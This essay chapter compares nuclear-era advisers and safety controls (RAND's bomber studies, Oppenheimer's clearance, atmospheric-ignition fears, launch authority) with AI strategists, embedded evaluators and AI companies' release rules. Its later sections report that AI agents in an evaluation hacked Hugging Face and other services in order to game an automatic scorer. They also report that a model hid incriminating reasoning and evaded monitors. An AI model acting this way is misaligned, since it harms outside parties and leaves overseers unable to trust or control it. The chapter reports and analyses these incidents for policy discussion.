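RAND had unusually good access to its client, the Air Force. According to a 1996 RAND retrospective, its founders wanted ready access to the Air Force at every level and as much freedom as possible to choose their research goals. RAND's analysts visited factories, depots and flight lines to see how the Air Force worked.

The Air Force moved toward the system RAND recommended, but it is hard to say how much RAND influenced the change. R-266 acknowledged that the current program already had many elements of the preferred system and was moving closer to it, and it attributed changes in the earlier plan to a growing stockpile of nuclear weapons. By then RAND had been briefing officers for about a year. RAND may have persuaded the Air Force or given it better reasons for something it was already inclined to do.

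In its 1956 follow-up, RAND warned that a well-planned surprise attack could still prevent the United States from striking back on any large scale. It recommended some fifty measures, costing about 5% of planned spending on the bomber force and its defense, and asked for less than $60 million to start the ones that would take longest. In RAND's view, a client with full authority over the bombers had still not fixed the problem after listening to RAND for several years.

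RAND also limited itself to studying how best to spend whatever budget the government chose, not how many bombers the United States needed. The results were secret, and readers of the 1956 report were not allowed to quote or summarize it without permission. Most people first saw Wohlstetter's reasoning in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", an article he published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959.

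### The advice Truman rejected

In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the US government on whether to build a hydrogen bomb at all. Congress had created the committee in 1946 to give the Atomic Energy Commission technical advice. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Edward Teller and other physicists wanted a crash program to develop the hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super".

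The General Advisory Committee met at the Commission's request on October 29 and 30, 1949. Its report (1949) lists the officials who briefed it, including the State Department's counselor, a member of the Commission's intelligence staff, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All eight members present opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them wrote that the "extreme dangers to mankind" wholly outweighed any military advantage, in a passage reprinted in Oppenheimer's *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949). They noted that only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power, and hoped that American restraint would set an example. The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to tell the world that developing it was wrong.

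Supporters of the Super said that the Soviet Union might build one anyway. The committee replied that the United States could retaliate adequately with the atomic bombs it already had. The members met again in December, and none wanted to change their advice.

The five commissioners were divided over the hydrogen bomb, and they thought the decision was not theirs. In a memorandum reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told President Truman that the problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead. He had asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and they said yes. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953.

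Advisers with an official client could expect a hearing but could not appeal if they were overruled. When the General Advisory Committee opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, its members could not take their case to the public because their report was secret until the 1970s. Citizens learned of Truman's decision to proceed from a short announcement and could not read the strongest argument against it.

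### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer went on advising the government until December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off his access to secrets. Kenneth Nichols, who had approved contracts for Groves during the war and was now the Commission's general manager, signed the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives, which the government had known about for years. One was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral and other grounds, and had kept opposing it after Truman's decision.

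A three-man board held hearings in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and its majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. On June 29, a day before his consulting contract was due to end, the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one to uphold the result. The majority cited his associations and what it called defects of character. Henry Smyth, author of the Smyth Report, dissented. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the process had been unfair.

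Oppenheimer could still lecture and write essays, but he could no longer see the evidence he needed to advise on weapons. The Commission could have let his contract lapse, but it revoked his clearance instead, which warned other scientists that they might lose theirs if they opposed a favored program.

### Shaping policy or justifying it

The historian Bruce Kuklick doubts that strategists had much influence even when officials listened. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), he studies RAND's analysts, Harvard scholars of decision-making, and intellectuals who held office, such as George Kennan and Henry Kissinger. In his account, leaders usually decided for political reasons and used the strategists' ideas to justify their decisions to the public and to themselves.

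Truman's decision fits this view, since he overruled his scientific advisers when their conclusion was politically awkward. Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, is a more ambiguous case. He said the United States needed to be able to destroy a set share of the Soviet population and industry after suffering an attack. His analysts had set that share near the point where extra warheads would add little destruction, and he used it to refuse the Air Force's requests for more missiles. The theory was partly a justification for a limit McNamara already wanted, but he might have had more trouble keeping to that limit without it.

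Kuklick's argument is weaker for technical questions. Wohlstetter and his colleagues are commonly credited with the "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers that took off on a warning turned back unless they received a further order. An officer who wanted a strong bomber force could adopt that idea without changing his goals. Judging by these cases, strategists had more influence over how the government protected and used its weapons than over whether it built them.

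### Four positions open to AI strategists

An AI strategist can work for an AI company, for a nonprofit that philanthropists support, for the government, or as an investor.

| Position | Who pays | What the adviser can see | Who must listen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company employee | The company, in salary and usually stock | Unreleased models, internal tests and colleagues' discussions, as far as the employer allows | Nobody; managers can overrule or dismiss the adviser |
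| Philanthropy-funded researcher | Foundations and other donors | Published material, plus whatever companies agree to show | Nobody |
| Government official | Taxpayers | Secret intelligence with a clearance; company models mostly by agreement | The official's own agency, though companies must obey it only where it has legal power |
| Investor | The fund's clients, through fees and a share of profits | Public filings and what companies tell their shareholders | Nobody, unless the stake carries enough votes |

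Wohlstetter got money, secret data and a powerful audience from a single client. An AI strategist usually has to give up at least one of these. Company employees see the most data, but their employers can punish them for what they say about it. Outside researchers can criticize any company but have to ask for evidence. Officials can give orders only if Congress has passed a law allowing it.

### RAND's donors

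RAND still earns most of its income from government contracts, but private donors have paid for a good deal of its work on AI. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Politico, RAND staff also helped draft the reporting requirements in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Donors' money thus quickly helped shape a government rule, though the rule did not last.

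Wohlstetter's team took the Air Force's goals as given. Some of RAND's recent work on AGI addresses broader questions than the Air Force posed. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, complained that few people were working on an overall national strategy for AI and its possible development into AGI or superintelligence. They offered six model strategies and some first steps that would make sense under any of them. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, asked which strategies are permissible. National leaders owe special protection to their own citizens, but they also have a duty to prevent grave harm to people of any nationality. Cibralic argued that leaders should first rule out strategies that risk an irreversible catastrophe, and only then favor their own country when choosing among the rest.

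RAND's closest modern counterpart to R-266 is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which examined how an attacker could steal a frontier model. It identified 38 kinds of attack and set out five levels of security, the highest of which might stop the most capable governments. Like the bomber study, it described a valuable asset, a capable enemy and a list of defenses. But in the 1950s one general could order the bombers moved, while no one person could order every AI company to secure its weights. Google DeepMind later chose to refer to RAND's levels in its safety framework.

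### Advisers with money at stake

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, had three authors with ties to philanthropy, government and business. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy has supported, and had become an adviser to xAI and Scale AI for a symbolic salary of one dollar. Eric Schmidt had chaired a federal commission on AI and invests in AI companies. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which sold data to AI developers and worked for the Department of Defense. Three months after the paper's publication, Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI and hired Wang to lead its effort to build superintelligence.

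The paper advised Washington against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, partly because China might sabotage one. That advice would leave the work with private companies, in which Schmidt and Wang had financial interests. The advice may still be right, and the paper also recommended that governments track advanced chips, which would burden the industry. But a government reader would want to know about the financial interests, and might reasonably ask someone who has none to check the argument.

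Leopold Aschenbrenner has been a foundation employee, a company employee and an investor. He worked for the FTX Future Fund, a foundation that closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022, and then joined an OpenAI team working on how to control superintelligent systems. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his account, the company said he had leaked information by sharing a planning document on safety with outside researchers. He had earlier sent the board a memo criticizing OpenAI's security, but OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

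Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that predicted AGI by about 2027 and an eventual government project to control it. People well outside the AI companies read the essays, and Ivanka Trump praised them publicly. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund with the same name. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion and held shares in companies that supply AI developers with chips and power. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe.

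As an investor, Aschenbrenner loses money if his forecasts are badly wrong, which gives him a better reason to be accurate than most essayists have. But he can also gain when other people believe his forecasts and buy the same stocks, and he has a reason to keep his best current analysis for his clients. No AI company has to follow his advice on safety, and the firms that supply an AI company's chips and power have little control over how it trains a model.

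### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had an early chance to investigate an AI company from inside after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and reported on the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first offered two days and later invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

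The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack, although the agents had been hacking into other systems for two months. Wijk and colleagues say they covered a somewhat longer period, June 26 to July 13. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Wijk said the AI analysis was often "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents under investigation.

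Even so, within seven weeks of the attack the team published a 91-page report that described the agents' behavior in more detail than OpenAI's account did. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted. One of them also published her own opinion within days, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The scientists who advised the Commission in 1949 could not have published anything comparable.

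METR wants future investigators to have much more access, so that they can run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For a deeper study, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether its behavior changed.

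### Promises of embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

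Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, to protect trade secrets.

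On November 16, OpenAI announced its program with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary by organization, and in several cases OpenAI decides what the organization may see. The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed published terms.

| Evaluator and company | Team or time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic may require narrow redactions, and METR may question them publicly |
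| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, data and pre-approved staff | What employees say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to publicly explain the limits on its work. These provisions let readers judge how far to trust a favorable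 report.

METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he welcomed the program but concluded that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

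Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no set standards yet, that the company expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. Both positions appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presented the program as part of the company's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. The published terms provide less than Altman promised.

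Money can also compromise evaluators, because a firm that wants to keep a large customer has a reason to soften bad news. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess. Nonprofits such as Transluce avoid this conflict of interest by refusing payment, but they still need the company's permission to return.

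Kuklick's argument suggests a further danger, that a company could use a favorable evaluation to justify a release it had already decided on. Evaluators can reduce this danger by publishing unfavorable findings, which METR's terms at Anthropic allow. The first reports from the new programs will be better evidence than the contracts.

### Scientists and employees who object

Some advice is unsolicited. In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report against using the atomic bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and make other countries distrust the United States. Franck took the report to Washington but could not get a meeting with Secretary of War Henry Stimson. Within days, a panel of four leading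 project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard next wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility. Szilard and 69 others at Chicago had signed it by July 17, 1945. He sent it through official channels to follow security rules, and Groves held it until August 1. Truman, who was at a conference in Germany, apparently never saw it.

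Many of the petitioners' colleagues supported them. In a July poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, a 46% plurality favored a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the bomb. The poll's wording was loose enough that some may have considered Hiroshima a demonstration. Still, the government had a simple way to learn what its scientists thought, and the poll had no visible effect.

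Joseph Rotblat decided in late 1944 to leave Los Alamos rather than petition. Security officers confronted him with a file that accused him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, but agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons. His departure could not persuade anyone at the time, because almost nobody knew why he had left. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization.

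Scientists had more success after the war, once the public knew about the bomb. They lobbied Congress against a bill that could have left atomic energy under strong military influence, and helped win the civilian Commission that the 1946 Act created. They did better this time partly because Congress had not yet made up its mind.

Employees of AI companies have been able to object in public from the start. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection for employees who warn about risks. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In July 2026, employees in the industry published another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The letter may have persuaded him, but so may the Hugging Face attack, which had alarmed the industry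 in the meantime.

AI employees have more freedom than the Chicago scientists, who could have gone to prison for publishing their report, but they can still lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three safety employees, who said afterward that they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The firings removed people who knew what the investigators needed, though the firings alone don't show that OpenAI was punishing the employees for their views.

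Employees who leave an AI company can argue their case publicly, whereas Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, had to wait until the war ended. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around AGI. He refused to sign its agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose stock worth most of his family's wealth. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, and criticizes OpenAI openly.

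### Freedom to publish and the missing client

Public argument helps correct mistakes. Anyone can read *Situational Awareness* or METR's report and point out an error. By contrast, the war games that RAND criticized in 1956 had reassured officials partly because few outsiders could check them. Publication also lets others take up advice after one decision-maker rejects it. An AI strategist who fails to persuade one company can turn to its competitors, Congress or the press.

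But no one has to act on a published argument. Each company can agree that the industry should slow down and still wait for its rivals to go first. Wohlstetter's study would probably have changed very little if he had needed to persuade a dozen competing air forces, each of which would have lost out to the others by moving its bombers.

The contrast has limits, because no nuclear adviser had a client with authority over the whole world. Wohlstetter could persuade the Air Force to move American bombers but had no say over Soviet ones, and fear of the Soviet program was a main reason Truman rejected his scientists' advice. AI strategists face a similar problem with China and another at home, where several companies make their own decisions. A federal regulator with legal authority over all of them could solve the domestic problem. It would also need to protect advisers who disagreed with it,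 because a powerful client can shut out an expert it finds inconvenient, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Oppenheimer.

For now, the closest thing strategists have to an official client is inside each company. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has said this committee can delay a model's release over safety concerns. If the committee delayed a release, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek could continue with their own models.

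## Who decides to run a catastrophic risk

Advisers can warn of a catastrophic risk, but whoever controls the technology decides whether to take that risk. During the Manhattan Project, a small group of physicists had to judge whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Presidents later took personal control over the use of nuclear weapons. At a frontier AI company, executives decide whether a dangerous model is safe enough to test and sell, under rules the company wrote.

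### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer brought a few physicists together in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. Edward Teller thought the explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might heat the surrounding air and spread around the world. Teller took his calculations to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe soon found unjustified assumptions in them.

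Oppenheimer took the train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, that the bomb might explode the air or the sea. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. By his own account, he and Oppenheimer agreed that nobody should make the bomb unless physicists could firmly conclude that this would not happen.

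Teller and Emil Konopinski wrote an unpublished report on the problem in 1943. The best-known analysis is Los Alamos report LA-602, which they wrote with Cloyd Marvin. It dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, so nobody could have relied on it to approve that test, although the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

LA-602 compares how fast a region of hot air gains and loses energy. Fusion adds energy, and electrons in the hot air radiate it away. Because air is transparent, most of the radiation escapes without warming the air nearby. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered.

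The physicists' margin of safety shrank as the temperature rose, becoming uncomfortably small at around 100 billion degrees. But to heat enough air to that temperature, a fission bomb would have had to burn more than a million kilograms of uranium or plutonium with perfect efficiency. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. They still called further work "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

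Later work strengthened their conclusion. In 1979, two Livermore scientists calculated that igniting the oceans would require seawater with about 20 times its actual concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

Many of the scientists at the first test had heard of the fear that the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. James Conant, who helped direct the project for Vannevar Bush's civilian research office, saw the flash and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. But Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst who wrote about the episode, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the question with the country's civilian leaders, and as far as anyone knows, neither Roosevelt nor Truman heard about it.

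Hitler apparently did hear of a similar fear. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not say for certain whether a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler was not pleased by the prospect of turning the earth into a glowing star. If Speer remembered correctly more than 20 years later, the leader of a dictatorship learned more about this risk than the leader of a democracy did. However, Germany gave up on a wartime bomb mainly because it would have taken too long.

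The project was secret, so the American public had no say in the decision, even though the bomb belonged to a democratic state. People in other countries, who would have died too, had no say either.

The argument that the scientists needed nobody's consent because they had shown ignition to be impossible depends on how sure they could have been. In October 1945 Teller told Fermi that he thought the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts.

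Outsiders could object only after the war. Before an underwater test in 1946, Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures who was about to win a Nobel Prize, asked Bethe whether the explosion might ignite the water. Bridgman admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe was very weak. He also worried that the public might turn against science if it learned the scientists had been careless. Groves received a copy of the message, but the test went ahead, and there is no clear sign that the message changed anything.

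### Three in a million

The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a 1959 magazine article. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

The project probably never used this limit. In his 1956 memoir, Compton described the standard as a firm conclusion that ignition could not happen. LA-602 compares energy gains and losses and gives no probability. Bethe rejected Buck's figure in 1976, writing that ignition was not a matter of probabilities but "simply impossible". Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or Compton may have used the figure to express how confident he felt.

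The figure is still useful as an illustration. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them amounts to 6,900 expected deaths:

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 = 6,900

World War II killed roughly 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day. By this arithmetic, an official who expected the bomb to shorten the war by one day could have justified the risk to the whole world.

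But 6,900 deaths spread across a war are very different from a small chance that everyone dies. Ignition would have prevented every later generation from existing, whereas an ordinary disaster leaves survivors who can have children. The calculation also leaves out consent, since it counts people in neutral countries even though they had no part in the decision.

It also leaves out the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that their analysis contained a serious error, and one chance in a hundred that the air would burn if it did. The combined chance is ten in a million, more than three times the supposed limit. When experts calculate a very small risk, most of the danger may come from the chance that their calculation is wrong.

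### The president's order and the locks

Truman did not at first decide on each use of the bomb. Groves drafted an Army order, dated July 25, 1945, for the Air Forces to drop the first bomb after about August 3 and more bombs as they became ready. On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman told the Army to drop no more without his express permission. A policy adopted in 1948 reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president.

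The U.S. president still has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, and may consult advisers but does not need their agreement. A military aide follows the president with a briefcase, nicknamed the "football", that contains the attack options. The president carries a card of codes, the "biscuit". Officers at the Pentagon use the codes to confirm the president's identity, then send the order to the crews, who can launch land-based missiles within minutes.

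The main argument for sole authority is speed. A missile can reach the United States from Russia in about half an hour, so a president who waited for Congress could lose many of the country's land-based weapons. In practice, presidents have not always held this authority alone. In the late 1950s, Eisenhower gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him.

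The military tries to make it impossible for anyone below the president to use nuclear weapons without authorization. It calls this surety, which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground missile center, two officers must turn their switches at the same time, and one person cannot reach both. Normally a crew in another center must do the same before the missiles launch.

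Coded locks prevent even the people guarding a nuclear weapon from using it without the code. Around 1960, members of Congress visiting Europe found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons in Europe. The Navy resisted similar controls on its submarines and relied on the crews' own procedures until the 1990s.

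Surety also covers accidents. In January 1961 a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. In 1968 the Defense Department required that the chance of a nuclear explosion from a new weapon be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident.

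None of these measures restrains the president, because the locks and the two-person rule let officers check whether an order is genuine but not whether it is wise.

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

AI companies have tried to write their own rules for dangerous decisions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

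A model reaches the "High" level if it could significantly increase an existing danger. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, a model could create a new kind of danger, so the safeguards must be in place even during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

OpenAI's staff test the model, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees, recommends which safeguards the model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision and can delay a release. OpenAI announced in its 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. Sam Altman left the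 committee then, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it had concluded the night before, based on its latest tests, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. The company ran more tests and had experts examine what Astra could do against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown security flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

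OpenAI announced on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the threshold, which covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also said its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, and it began the release two days later. The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work.

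This sequence makes it hard to tell how strictly OpenAI followed its own rule. It had delayed parts of Astra's development in August and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. By the time it declared Astra Critical, it had also decided that the safeguards were sufficient, so it never had to announce a complete halt under the rule. A cautious company that prepared its safeguards early would leave the same record as one that waited to apply the label until it was ready to release. OpenAI also didn't say in the September 1 announcement which executives had approved the release or whether anyone had objected.

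The published evidence was mixed. When attackers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving other safeguards to catch the remaining 8.5% of Astra's cases. OpenAI also tempted both models to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving an assigned task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none.

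But Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published on the day of release, disclosed that the model had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days later, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model was reliable. A model might also behave better because it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI had decided that these problems did not justify keeping Astra off the market, and it didn't need a government license to release it.

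### A test that harmed outsiders

Less than two months before Astra's release, an internal OpenAI test harmed outsiders. In its first public account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring how well its models could hack, and had left off some of the safeguards its products use because they would have hidden what the models could do. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a statement in which Altman called the attack "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models".

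OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The attack peaked between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face detected the intruder, stopped it, and told the public on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert pointed to OpenAI's own agents on July 19, and the company found the evidence on July 20. It later admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

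METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents communicated on the unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The outside investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. By then the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and they wanted to make the scorer accept those answers. OpenAI had first reported that the agents wanted the answers to their test. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time and a task that might be impossible. About 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%.

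People at OpenAI chose to test powerful hacking agents with reduced safeguards, and they relied on the isolation of the test environment to protect everyone else. Nobody at OpenAI chose the agents' attack on Hugging Face, which bore part of the risk without having agreed to it. The agents also got into accounts on four other online services, though OpenAI reported no wider damage to the providers.

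Nuclear tests harmed outsiders in a similar way. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but an ingredient of the fuel reacted in a way they had not foreseen, and the yield was 15. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of the Japanese fishing boat whose radioactive ash Rotblat investigated. The physical harm was far worse than any known from the Hugging Face attack, but both tests harmed outsiders because the people in charge had misjudged what their technology would do. The Americans at Bikini saw almost immediately that the explosion was too large, whereas OpenAI's staff did not know that their test had gone wrong.

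The attack showed that a rule about releases comes too late for some risks. OpenAI's 2025 framework already required some protection against misbehaving models when a High-level model was used widely within the company, but it tied many of its safeguards to release. OpenAI acknowledged the growing risks of developing and testing models internally in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For Astra, it added stricter isolation, encrypted the stored model, and monitored the model's work with a system that could alert staff to stop it. A version of Astra also had to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. These measures are closer to nuclear surety, although a model can look for a way around its safeguards and a warhead can't.

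### Gibbons's argument about mandates

Rebecca Gibbons argued in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that the president and the head of an AI company can each make a decision that harms millions of people. A nuclear launch kills directly, while an AI model causes harm later, when people misuse it. Gibbons wrote that giving one person so much responsibility is dangerous in both cases.

Gibbons argued that the comparison fails because AI executives face weaker checks than a US president. Voters choose the president, and Congress can impeach one. The vice president and cabinet can use the 25th Amendment to remove a president who is unfit, and officers can refuse an illegal order. AI executives have no democratic mandate and answer to investors. Employees may resign in protest, but the executives still decide what to release. Gibbons concluded that corporate goodwill is not enough and that the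 public needs regulation that applies to every company.

She is right about the mandate. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on military and intelligence uses of AI describes a chain of command from the American people, through their elected president, to the soldier. No similar chain connects the public to OpenAI's decision to release Astra. But the mandate has limits. Citizens of other countries cannot vote for the American president, though they would suffer most from an American nuclear attack, and few American voters choose a president mainly on judgment in a nuclear crisis.

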